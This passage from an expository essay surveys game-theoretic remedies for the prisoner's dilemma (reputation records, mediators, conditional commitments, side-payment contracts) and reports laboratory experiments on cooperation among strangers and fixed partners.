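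This tolerance doesn't help a player who is one defection short of the limit and meets someone with a bad record. The strategy requires her to defect, which gives her a bad record too. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, she would lose 2.5 points by cooperating, but could then go on cooperating with good partners until she next met a bad one. If a share *s* of players have good records, she can expect *s*/(1 − *s*) meetings with good partners before then, each worth 1 point. She will defect only if these meetings are worth no more than 2.5 points in total, so *s* cannot exceed about 71%. Even at 71%, both partners have good records in only about half of all meetings. Such strategies can do no better in this example when lives are long and errors rare, and with the original payoff table they cannot sustain cooperation at all.

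These limits loosen when the record includes a little context. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that if updates to the record can depend on both players' actions, a population can sustain any action that leaves its members better off than the worst payoff others could force on them. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if new partners see only how a player treated people who cooperated. Those partners don't see defections against people who also defected, so punishing a likely defector carries little risk.

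### When honest partnerships fail

Real records often show only how a deal turned out. In Fudenberg and Wolitzky's comparison between communities and fixed pairs, a record lists the successes and failures of a player's past partnerships. A partnership can succeed only if both partners cooperate, and even then it sometimes fails. After a failure, a player's record turns bad with some probability, which the community keeps as low as it can while still deterring defection.

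Suppose one in ten honest partnerships fails and players are patient. Fudenberg and Wolitzky's formulas then give the highest average payoffs below, as normalised scores, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation:

| Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Fixed pair | Community with records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 1 (original payoff table) | 0.89 | 0 |

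The difference arises because a failure in the record doesn't show who was at fault. A player who meets someone with a bad record expects him to defect, so she defects too, and a failure goes on her own record. Bad luck in one partnership can therefore spoil the records of people outside it, whereas in a fixed pair it hurts only the two partners.

This result depends on an assumption about how partners coordinate. Fudenberg and Wolitzky suppose that two partners never both defect if cooperating would also be an equilibrium between them and leave both better off. Without this assumption, people with good records could cooperate with someone who has a bad record, and only others with bad records would defect against that person. Bad luck would no longer spread, and if the gain from defecting were small enough, a community could do as well as a fixed pair.

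A practical way to limit the damage is to let players decline a match without getting a failure on their record. This would raise the community's score in the middle row from 0.69 to 0.89. Players with good records could then turn away the others at no risk to themselves.

### When players edit their own records

Players may also be able to remove bad entries. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) gives the example of restaurants that bribe customers to delete bad reviews on Yelp. In Pei's model, players can erase the signal from any round but cannot invent one. Partners see the remaining signals, but not how many games a player has played.

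Because a player can always erase the latest signal and keep her old record, her expected future earnings never fall. She cooperates only if doing so will raise them enough to make up for what she loses now. If δ = 0.8, mostly because of impatience, she can expect to play for a thousand rounds. In the original payoff table, her discounted future earnings must lie between 5 points, if she earns 1 in every round, and 15, if she earns 3. Cooperating loses her 1 point now, so it must raise her earnings from the next round onwards by at least 1.25. They can rise by that much at most eight times on average, after which she has no reason to cooperate for the rest of her thousand rounds.

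Players who expect to leave very soon don't cooperate either, because they have too little to look forward to. Pei finds some cooperation when players expect to stay for an intermediate length of time, in games where defecting is more tempting against a cooperator than against a defector. Juniors, who have never cooperated, become seniors by cooperating once. Seniors defect against everyone, and juniors cooperate with them to become seniors themselves. If players stay too long, almost everyone is a senior, and there are too few juniors to exploit for becoming a senior to be worthwhile.

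This reverses the earlier finding about payoffs. With records that nobody can edit, first-order information supports cooperation when defecting is more tempting against a defector. Under the same payoff condition but with erasable records, Pei finds no cooperation in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in players' payoffs. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, had found that players who can erase their records never cooperate in a strict equilibrium. Pei's cooperative equilibrium is consistent with this result because it isn't strict, since juniors are indifferent when they meet each other.

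These results depend on partners not knowing how long a player has been active. A restaurant with twelve good reviews looks the same whether it has served fifteen customers or fifteen thousand. If the platform also showed the number of customers, readers could learn something from the missing reviews.

### A single bit, read once

At the other extreme, *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a record that consists of a single mark. Each person plays once when young, with an old partner, and once when old, with a new young partner. Someone who defects on a cooperating partner receives a stigma, which only the next partner sees. Self-interested old people always defect because they will not play again. Some people are honest, which means they cooperate with anyone who has no stigma and defect on anyone who has one.

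A self-interested young person may therefore cooperate with an old partner who might be honest, to keep a clear record for the second game. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. If between one half and two thirds of people are honest, there are two stable outcomes. Either all self-interested young people cooperate with old partners who have clear records, or none do.

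Which outcome arises depends on expectations. When 55% of people are honest, Li and Lukyanov's formula implies that cooperation takes hold if people expect more than about 45% of the self-interested young to cooperate. When 60% are honest, the threshold falls to about 24%. A larger share of honest people therefore makes the good outcome easier to reach by lowering the rate of cooperation at the tipping point.

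Forgiveness can easily undo this cooperation. When 60% of players are honest, full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if the system clears more than one stigma in nine before the next game. If it clears them all, every self-interested player defects. The model depends on the honest players, because without them young players would meet only old partners who were certain to defect. The system also has to verify that the victim was cooperating, so the stigma contains some context even though it is only one bit.

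### Identity, entries and interpretation

A record can deter a player only if the player cannot discard it by taking a new name. In most of these models, newcomers start with a clean record and partners cooperate with them, so a new identity would cancel the punishment.

The entries must also be true, and in these models the system records them automatically. In practice, each partner may blame the other, and outsiders may have no practical way to find out who cheated. Heller and Mohlin consider records that show only whether a past match ended in mutual cooperation or conflict. Cooperation is then possible only if a defector gains less than half of what a cooperating partner loses. The original payoff table is exactly on this boundary, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2.

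Even true entries help little if people draw different conclusions from them. Suppose that after punishing Ana, Cal had been paired with Dee, who had never heard what Ana did to Ben. Dee would have mistaken Cal's defection for cheating and defected on him, and people who knew the whole story would have held that against her. Clark and colleagues expect such disagreements to matter little if partners learn how they rate each other before they act, but they leave open what happens when the ratings stay private.

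Nowak and Sigmund simulated image scoring with private ratings. About ten onlookers saw each decision, and only they updated their opinion of the player. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

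## What theory says about mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts remove the gain from cheating within a single meeting, so they work without a record of past conduct. Most of the difficulty lies in getting players to adopt them.

### Delegating to a mediator

With a mediator that cooperates only if both players delegate, and otherwise defects for the one who does, each player has three options:

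| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the top left are the original dilemma. If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by either delegating or defecting. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by either delegating or defecting. If Column delegates, Row earns 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. Cooperating on her own always earns Row less than delegating. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than another option and sometimes does better.

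Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player whose partner defects earns 1 whether she delegates or defects. But delegating never earns Row less than defecting, and if she thinks there is a one in ten chance that Column will delegate, she expects to earn 0.1 more by delegating.

The general theory comes from Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009). In a mediated equilibrium, the mediator's plan makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. As Ivanov and colleagues explain, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff, and that the only information the mediator needs from the players is who has delegated.

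Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in a stricter test, which an outcome passes only if no group of players can change their actions together so that every member gains. No outcome of the original dilemma passes. If both players cooperate, either would gain by defecting alone, and if both defect, they would both gain by switching together. Once the mediator is available, joint delegation passes, because neither player gains by being the only one to withdraw and no outcome gives both more than 2. Joint defection still fails, so players who can talk beforehand have a reason to settle on delegation.

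In larger groups, a player may gain by not delegating to the mediator. Suppose the mediator in the three-player public goods game contributes for whoever delegates. If two players delegate, their contributions grow to 3 units, and each of the three players receives 1. The outsider also keeps his own unit, so he ends with 2, more than the 1.5 he would get by joining. To make joining worthwhile, the mediator must contribute only when all three delegate. An outsider then ends with 1, but so do the other two, so a single player who carelessly stays out deprives everyone of the gains.

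In other games, punishing an outsider can leave the delegators even worse off. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021) give the example of a punishing mediator that sends all its clients to the restaurant an outsider has chosen, which makes the evening worse for the outsider and the clients. They propose a mediator that never punishes. Each player submits an action and says whether to delegate, and the mediator then makes the change that most raises the delegators' total payoff without making any of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who submit defection and delegate move from 1 each to 2 each. Unlike the simpler mediator, this one has to observe the outsiders' actions.

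### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Two players can get the same result without sharing a mediator. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorcing couple who face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who appears in person. If the lawyers know each other's type, hiring a flexible one is weakly dominant, for the same reasons that delegating to the mediator is.

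A lawyer of this kind responds to the other side's choice of lawyer, not to what that lawyer eventually does. This avoids circularity. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Likewise, if one player commits to copying the other's move and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is possible. A flexible lawyer has one definite response to each type of opponent, so every pairing of such lawyers produces an outcome.

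Folk theorems for repeated games show that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what the others cannot stop her from getting. Kalai and colleagues prove that two players can reach the same range of payoffs in a single play of any finite game if they have a rich enough set of commitments to choose from. The commitments are voluntary, because each player can instead choose an action in the original game without the other player's commitment reacting to it.

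In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself a payoff of 1. The theorem therefore covers payoffs of 2 each, but also 1 each. It also covers an arrangement in which both cooperate half the time and Row exploits Column the other half, which gives Row 2.5 and Column 1. The theorem shows how much commitments make possible, but it is little help in predicting which outcome will occur.

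Arrangements like this last one need a random draw that neither side can rig. Kalai and colleagues suggest one for a couple who must decide who gets something they cannot divide. Each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first person gets it, and otherwise the second does. Someone who picks a number at random has an even chance whatever the other person picks. In repeated play, the two could take turns instead.

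All this depends on each side seeing what the other has committed to. A player who could pass off a tough lawyer as a flexible one would earn 3. Choosing a representative is also a game, and the position paper *AI Mediators* (2025) applies this idea to software. Companies design agents to act for them, and each design's performance depends on what competitors have built, so the paper argues for mediating the design stage.

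### Why advice is not enough

An adviser can recommend cooperation to both players, or randomise and send each a private message, as in Robert Aumann's theory of correlated equilibrium. But once Row has her message, her choice cannot change Column's action, so she gains 1 by defecting, as she would without the adviser.

With flexible lawyers, Row would gain 1 by appearing in person and being aggressive, but Column's lawyer would then turn aggressive too, which would cost her 2. Neither advice nor an unconditional commitment has this effect. If Row publicly binds herself to cooperate whatever happens, Column's best reply is to defect and earn 3.

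### Paying for cooperation

Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2, so both gain if he pays her between 1 and 2 to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues trace the idea of such payments to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on people whose actions affect others. If the people involved can bargain freely and enforce their agreements, they have a reason to keep bargaining until no further gain is available.

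In the contract that Tewolde and colleagues use for their proofs, each player who cooperates collects a payment *t* from every other player. For two players, the payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| Row defects | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, Row earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. Against a defector, she earns *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore strictly dominant if *t* is more than 1, as in the earlier example with a payment of 1.5. Once signed, such a contract, unlike a mediator, removes mutual defection as an equilibrium.

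The two conditions coincide only because defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects. If a lone cooperator earned −1 instead of 0, the payment would have to exceed 2 to make cooperation dominant. With a payment between 1 and 2, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria, and the players would again have to trust each other to cooperate.

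When both players cooperate, the two payments cancel and no money changes hands, but each player must still be able to pay. In the original table, a defector can pay from her winnings as long as *t* is no more than 3. The payment must be larger in the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues study, where an investor hands money to someone who can share the returns and earn 10 or keep everything and earn 20. It has to exceed 10, which is all that an honest partner earns from the deal. The payment can be small in the public goods game, where a contributor gives up only half a unit on balance and collects from two people, so anything above a quarter of a unit from each is enough.

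Players can also agree to exchange shares of their earnings, without specifying how anyone must act. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates the smallest shares players must give away to make cooperation dominant. Suppose each player keeps a share *s* and gives the rest to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3*s*. Against a defector, cooperating yields 3(1 − *s*) and defecting yields 1. Cooperation is at least as good in both cases if *s* is no more than two thirds, so each player must give away at least a third of their earnings. Enforcing the agreement requires verifying those earnings but not establishing who cooperated.

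### Promises that nobody has to accept

Players might simply announce such payments. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with the same incentives as the original table, in which each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. A player who defects on a cooperator then earns 3 − 1 = 2, the same as by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

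If defection is slightly more tempting, no pair of promises can sustain mutual cooperation. Suppose a lone defector earns 3.5 instead of 3. Row could then promise Column a little more than 1 for cooperating while she defects. Column would agree, because he would otherwise earn 1 or less, and Row would keep almost 2.5. Column cannot prevent this with promises of his own, because Row can also promise to return whatever he pays her. He can do the same to her, so each would need almost 2.5 to refrain, but mutual cooperation yields only 4 between them. Under the original payoffs, the same plan earns Row slightly less than 2, so she has no reason to try it.

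Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed more generally that binding promises can leave players with inefficient outcomes even when everyone knows the payoffs and contracting is free. Whether one-sided promises can achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, as the example shows, although Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie for the claim that they cannot. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) cite work by Ziss that likewise rules out the efficient outcome only for certain prisoner's dilemmas.

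A promise to pay can also serve as a threat. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach each other and choose whether to swerve:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best outcome for the pair is for Row to swerve and Column to go straight, which yields 3 in total. But suppose Row promises to pay Column 20 if this happens. Swerving would then leave her with −19 when Column goes straight, worse than the −10 of a crash, so she will go straight whatever he does. Column then has to swerve, so Row earns 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, and the total falls to 2.

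### Consent and small steps

The obvious repair is to let the other player refuse. Tewolde and colleagues name Yamada (2003) among those who followed up Jackson and Wilkie's result with contracts that need acceptance. Geffner and colleagues study a version in which, after all promises are public, each player can vote to cancel the whole set and play the original game. Their example has these payoffs:

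| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Row plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Column earns more from A whatever Row does, so both play A and earn nothing, although they would earn 7 in total if both played B. If Row can make a binding promise alone, she needs to offer Column only 1 for him to be willing to play B when she does. He would then end up with −2, worse off than if she had promised nothing. If he can cancel the promise, she has to offer enough for him to earn more than 0. For example, if she promises 6, she earns 4 and he earns 3.

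Geffner and colleagues think players can rarely cancel other people's binding promises in practice. They reach nearly the same outcomes without cancellation by having players make promises in small steps. In each round players can add promises only up to a cap, and the next round takes place only if everyone agrees to continue. With a cap of 1, Row promises 1 in each of six rounds and then both play B. If anyone departs from the schedule, both stop and play A. This fallback works because the cap keeps any single round of promises too small to make either player abandon A alone. In Chicken, Row would need many rounds to build up her threat, and Column could end the process after the first.

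Except in some degenerate cases, this procedure can take players from any Nash equilibrium of a finite game to any division of the highest total payoff that leaves everyone better off. It does not ensure that they will get there, because they may disagree about the division. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default, such as an equal split. The procedure can also create new inefficient equilibria, but these stay close to the original ones because any player can stop after one round.

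Other models of bargaining over payments have the same weakness. In *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), players can make offers that bind only if the other side accepts and offers something in return. Players reach efficient agreements if each keeps the same rule for accepting offers throughout, but some equilibria are inefficient if the rules can change during the negotiation. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) considers a player who must act on another's message. If that player commits to payments first, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but other equilibria can lower the total payoff.

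### Who gets the gains

A contract that both players must accept can still favor one of them. Suppose Row drafts a contract under which Column pays her 0.9 if both cooperate, and a lone defector pays the other player 2.5. Cooperation is then dominant for both, so Row earns 2.9 and Column earns 1.1. Column would earn 1 without a contract, so he does better to sign if he cannot make a counter-offer.

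A mediator is less able to favour one player because it can only choose among the game's actions. To favour Row, it would sometimes have to defect for her while cooperating for Column, which lowers the pair's total by a point each time. Column would still delegate as long as he expected more than 1, so Row could average at most 2.5, and the pair would then earn 3.5 in total. With a contract, she can get almost 3 while the pair still earns 4.

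Tewolde and colleagues note that some contract rules, such as those of Haupt and co-authors (2024), exclude inefficient equilibria but produce unequal payoffs. Changing partners can reduce this inequality. If chance decides who drafts the contract in each new pair, payoffs of 2.9 and 1.1 average out to 2. The inequality remains in a lasting pair where the same player always drafts.

### One theorem for all four remedies

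Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four remedies. If some combination of actions would leave every player better off than a Nash equilibrium of the game, the players can earn those better payoffs in subgame perfect equilibrium with a mediator or a contract. Repeated play or records also work if the continuation probability is high enough. The records must go back to the first round and cover partners' partners, so that players can apply the standing rule. For records of a player's own matches only, Tewolde and colleagues prove the weaker result that a Nash equilibrium exists, which may rest on threats that nobody would carry out.

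Their proofs for mediators and contracts also cover how players choose one. Every player can make a proposal, and all then vote. For a mediator, the equilibrium strategy runs as follows:

1. Propose the mediator that cooperates for everyone if all delegate, and otherwise plays the original equilibrium for those who do.
2. Vote for that mediator and no other.
3. Delegate if it wins. If another wins, ignore it and play the original equilibrium.

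No player gains by departing from this. If a different mediator wins the vote, the others will ignore it, so a player does best to ignore it too. If the intended mediator wins, a player who stays out gets at most her original equilibrium payoff, so she also wants that mediator to win. The same argument applies to contracts, except that a payment large enough to make cooperation dominant replaces the mediator's plan.

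The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists but does not exclude bad ones. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under every remedy. In that equilibrium, a contract fails at the signing stage. Players would cooperate once both had signed, but if Row expects Column to reject the contract, her own signature changes nothing, so she may as well reject it too.

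The remedies differ in how easily players can escape universal defection. In repeated play at δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns 4 against a partner who always defects, while always defecting earns 5. Against a grim-trigger partner, grim trigger earns 10 and always defecting earns 7. A newcomer therefore has reason to try grim trigger only if at least a quarter of potential partners use it. If a mediator charges nothing, a newcomer has reason to delegate to it as long as any share of potential partners do.

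The same is true when successful behaviour spreads through a population. If a share *d* of players delegate and the rest defect, delegators earn 1 + *d* on average and defectors earn 1. Delegators therefore become more common from any starting point, although slowly while they are few. The same holds for players who are willing to sign a contract, provided that signing does not lower their payoff when the partner refuses. If signing reduced their payoff by 0.1 in every meeting, even when the partner refused, they would spread only if they started as more than a tenth of the population.

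### What the remedies need

In place of further meetings, mediators and contracts have requirements of their own:

| | Repeated play | Records | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further meetings | With the same partner | With anyone | None | None |
| Information | The partner's past actions | True entries that new partners can read | Who has delegated | Who cooperated, or what each player earned |
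| Enforcement | The partner | Later partners | The mediator, which acts for those who delegate | Someone who can make a defector pay |
| Transferable payoff | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agreement | On what counts as defection | On how to judge a record | On one mediator and its plan | On one set of terms |

A contract fails if nobody can establish who cooperated or if a defector disappears before paying. Suppose a defector has to pay *t* with probability *r*. The expected payment, *rt*, must exceed 1 to deter defection. At *t* = 1.5, enforcement must succeed more than two thirds of the time. Doubling the payment to 3 lowers this threshold to one third, but players may be unable to afford it. They could each deposit the money beforehand if they trust whoever holds it.

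Payments also require something worth about as much to the recipient as to the giver. Money usually qualifies, but Tewolde and colleagues note that an object to which its owner is emotionally attached does not. Mediators can help in such cases because they don't redistribute anything.

But the players have to trust the mediator. Row would gain 1 by secretly defecting on a partner who has also delegated, so she might offer the mediator a bribe of up to 1. If the mediator collects a fee of 0.1 from each of the two players in every meeting, and would lose its clients for good by cheating them, it has to expect at least five more rounds of business, worth 1 in fees, to refuse the bribe. Cooperation in this case still depends on future business between the mediator and its clients, even if the two players never meet again.

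Reputation can also be what enforces a contract. Willis and colleagues observe that people sometimes keep their promises to preserve a trustworthy reputation. A contract that relies on this has all the difficulties of records. It avoids them only if something else, such as a court or a deposit, secures the payment.

Finally, the players must adopt the same proposal. A payment of either 1.5 or 1.6 would make cooperation dominant, but if each player signs only the version she drafted, neither takes effect. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that players can usually solve the problem by talking. Tewolde and colleagues added the vote to their design because they feared that players would fail to coordinate when several proposals were similar.

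### The cost of a new agreement

None of these results charges players for reaching an agreement. Suppose each spends *c* points on negotiating a contract with every new partner, and that a pair stays together for *L* rounds on average. Each then earns about 2 − *c*/*L* a round, compared with 1 if they defect without a contract. The costs below are invented, purely to show the arithmetic:

| Average rounds with each partner | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1.5 |
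|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The contract is worth having if *L* is greater than *c*. If it costs 1.5, it benefits partners who meet twice but leaves partners who meet only once worse off than mutual defection. Grim trigger works if a pair plays at least two rounds on average. A contract that costs less than 2 can therefore help partners who separate too soon for grim trigger to work. If it costs more than 2, any partners who stay together long enough to recover the cost could also cooperate through grim trigger alone.

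This comparison favours repeated play, because it assumes that pairs break up only by chance. When players can leave at will, new partners have to defect on each other for two rounds to deter serial cheats, and each of them also loses 2 points this way. A contract that takes fewer points from each player is then better even for long-term partners, provided that cheats can't escape the penalty by leaving.

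Standard contract terms reduce the cost for each new pair. Willis and colleagues favour a single agreement on shares at the start, partly because players who contract over individual actions may have to pay for a new contract at every step. A mediator can reduce the cost further, because many pairs can use the same published plan. If designing the plan costs 500 points and pairs use it in a thousand meetings, each player's share is a quarter of a point per meeting, however often players change partners.

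## Laboratory experiments with people

In theory, patient strangers can sustain cooperation, but they can also all defect. Experiments can show which outcome people reach. An experimenter can keep the payoffs and expected length of the game the same and change only who plays whom.

### One partner or many

For *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (2008), Duffy and Ochs ran 28 sessions with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The payoffs in cents were ten times those in the original table, so two cooperators earned 20 cents each and two defectors earned 10 cents each. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9. A typical session had about 100 rounds, split into about ten games.

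In some sessions, each student kept the same partner for a whole game and got a new one for the next. In others, the computer re-paired everyone at random after every round, and students knew nothing about their partners' past. Both arrangements allow full cooperation in theory. A δ of 0.9 is well above the threshold for fixed pairs, and Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion strategies are an equilibrium under random pairing for every even group size up to 30.

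The students cooperated in these percentages of their decisions:

| | First half of session | Second half | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, 14 students | 46.2 | 63.4 | 54.9 |
| Fixed pairs, 6 students | 39.9 | 63.4 | 50.5 |
| Random pairs, 14 students | 10.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Random pairs, 6 students | 17.8 | 12.1 | 14.9 |

Each row is an average of only three or four sessions, but in both group sizes every session with fixed pairs had more cooperation than any session with random pairs.

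The gap came from experience. In the first round, 48% of students in the larger fixed-pair sessions cooperated, compared with 43% in the random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Students in random pairs often tried cooperating again when a new game began, but fewer did so as the session went on. In fixed pairs, more and more students started new games by cooperating.

In four other sessions, Duffy and Ochs changed the matching halfway through without warning. When students moved from fixed to random pairs, cooperation fell at once and soon approached zero. When they moved from random to fixed pairs, cooperation rose at once and reached high levels. The same people cooperated or defected depending on whether their partner would come back, and a habit of cooperating with fixed partners did not carry over to strangers.

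Keeping the same partner seems to encourage cooperation because of the rounds still to come. Duffy and Ochs describe an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó (2005), in which people cooperated less in games with a known last round than in games of the same expected length with an uncertain end. They also cite a review by Andreoni and Croson (2002) of public goods experiments with a fixed number of rounds, in which keeping the same group had no consistent effect on contributions.

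### Why the threat of collapse did not deter

Duffy and Ochs looked more closely at the students who defected on strangers. Before three of the random sessions, they asked the 14 students in each session how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate in a single game before they would too. Of the 42 students, 14 said they would never cooperate, and the other 28 gave numbers that averaged eight.

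In the single game that followed, two, four and five students cooperated in the three sessions, and everyone learned the result for their session. That was too few for most of the willing students. In the repeated game with random pairs, those 28 students cooperated in 6.5% of their decisions and the other 14 in 1.4%.

According to these answers, two thirds of the students were prepared to cooperate in a single game if enough others did. The theory leaves this out, because a player who cares only about the payoffs in the table never cooperates in a single game. Cooperation failed because fewer people cooperated than these students required. The students who refused outright were not necessarily the incorrigible defectors of Sugaya and Wolitzky's model. Only 7% of students with fixed partners cooperated in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with 75% of those in random pairs, so many people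 who defect against strangers would apparently cooperate with a partner who stays.

Duffy and Ochs conclude that students may have treated the repeated game with strangers much like a series of single games. As evidence, they combined each student's stated number with the student's forecast of how many others would cooperate in each round, and correctly predicted 89% of decisions. I find this less persuasive than it sounds because the students defected 96% of the time, so predicting defection every time would have been more accurate.

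### Strangers in groups of four

Strangers can cooperate much more than this. In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) put 160 Purdue University students into groups of four. The computer split each group into random pairs every round, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.95. Each student played five games and never shared a group with the same person twice.

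In the basic version, students saw only what happened in their own pair and could not tell who their partner was. They still cooperated 59.5% of the time. The rate rose from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two, whereas cooperation among Duffy and Ochs's strangers had fallen with experience.

Several features of Camera and Casari's experiment made cooperation easier. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator 5. Defecting therefore gained a player 5 points, while mutual cooperation earned each player 15 more than mutual defection. In Duffy and Ochs's game, both differences were 10 cents. In a group of four, contagion can deter cheating if δ is at least 0.44 with Camera and Casari's payoffs, compared with 0.69 with Duffy and Ochs's. Camera and Casari's games also lasted twice as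 long on average as Duffy and Ochs's.

Group size also mattered. When Camera and Casari had groups of 14 students play an otherwise identical game, cooperation was 23.6%, although each group played only one game. About 55% of the students cooperated at first, so the collapse again came later. Duffy and Ochs had found no significant difference between groups of 6 and 14, but they ran only three sessions with the smaller groups, which cooperated twice as much as the larger ones.

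This pattern partly agrees with the theory. Fudenberg and Wolitzky expect communities to do best where the temptation to defect is small, and the experiment with the smaller temptation did have more cooperation. But in theory, people in all these groups were patient enough for full cooperation to be an equilibrium, including the groups where cooperation almost disappeared.

### Do people spread the punishment?

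Defection spread in the groups of four. Camera and Casari estimate that after meeting a defector, a student became more than 40 percentage points less likely to cooperate with anyone. The effect showed no sign of fading within five rounds. However, many students did not exactly follow the strategy of cooperating until they met a defection and defecting afterwards. About 40% of behaviour in the basic version was inconsistent with everyone following it.

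Students did not use amnesties either. In both experiments, everyone saw the random number that decided whether the game would continue. They could have used a high number as a signal to forget the past, as Ellison proposed, but Camera and Casari found that cooperation rarely resumed after a defection.

The other three versions of their experiment added information or a way to punish. Each version had 40 students, who formed 50 groups over the five games. The last column is the normalised score, expressed as a percentage:

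| What students had | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of their own pair | 73.5% | 59.5% | 59.5 |
| Also the actions of the whole group, without names | 70.5% | 58.6% | 58.6 |
| Results of their own pair and a way to fine the partner | 84.5% | 74.2% | 65.2 |
| The full history of each named member | 87.0% | 81.5% | 81.5 |

Showing students everyone's actions without names made no difference. They mostly ignored defections in the other pair and reacted to those they suffered themselves. In theory, the information should have strengthened deterrence. If all four students defected as soon as anyone did, a cheat would lose all future cooperation at once, and a δ of only 0.25 would deter her.

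Names helped cooperation a great deal, but students made little use of them to track reputations. They defected on people who had cheated them personally and mostly kept cooperating with people who had cheated someone else. In effect, each student had three separate partnerships and played with one of the three partners, chosen at random, each round.

In a group of four, punishment by the victim alone is enough to deter cheating. Suppose Ana cheats Ben, gains 5 points and loses his cooperation for good. She meets him in a third of later rounds and loses 15 points each time, an average of 5 a round. At δ = 0.95 she can expect 19 more rounds, so she loses about 95 points in total. In a group of a hundred she would meet Ben about once in 99 rounds and lose only about 3 points, less than she gained. The success of the named histories is therefore good evidence that people cooperate when they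 can recognise partners who return, but much weaker evidence that they would cooperate with strangers whose records they can read.

The groups in these comparisons also overlap. In each version, the same 40 students formed all 50 groups over two sessions, but the statistical tests treat each group as independent. Camera and Casari acknowledge that the groups are strictly independent only in the first game.

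### Records of strangers

Duffy and Ochs tested records more directly, in groups of 14 students paired at random. In three sessions, students saw what their new partner had done in the previous round. Cooperation averaged 17.3%, compared with 7.5% without information, but the difference was not statistically significant. In four other sessions, they saw the average payoff in their partner's last match. An average of 15 cents meant that one of the two players had defected, but didn't show which. Cooperation averaged 17.6%, which was significantly higher than without information but far below the 54.9% in fixed pairs.

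In theory, a record of the last action can support full cooperation at these payoffs if players use Takahashi's strategies. The students cooperated far less than that. One possible reason is the flaw in image scoring. A student who defected on a known cheat damaged her own record, so cheats may have had little reason to fear punishment.

People could avoid the problem by asking whether a defection was justified. But Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Milinski and co-authors (2001) as evidence that people's behaviour better fits first-order rules, which are based only on what someone did. If this is right, a standing system may need to do the reasoning for its users, for example by labelling justified refusals.

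Other experiments suggest that records of a partner's past play affect cooperation more at first than later. Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000) showed players different parts of a partner's history in an indefinitely repeated game with random pairs. Duffy and Ochs report that this information had a large effect on initial cooperation, but that cooperation then declined. Camera and Casari report that cooperation averaged 19%, falling from 25% in the first two games to 11% in the fifth to seventh.

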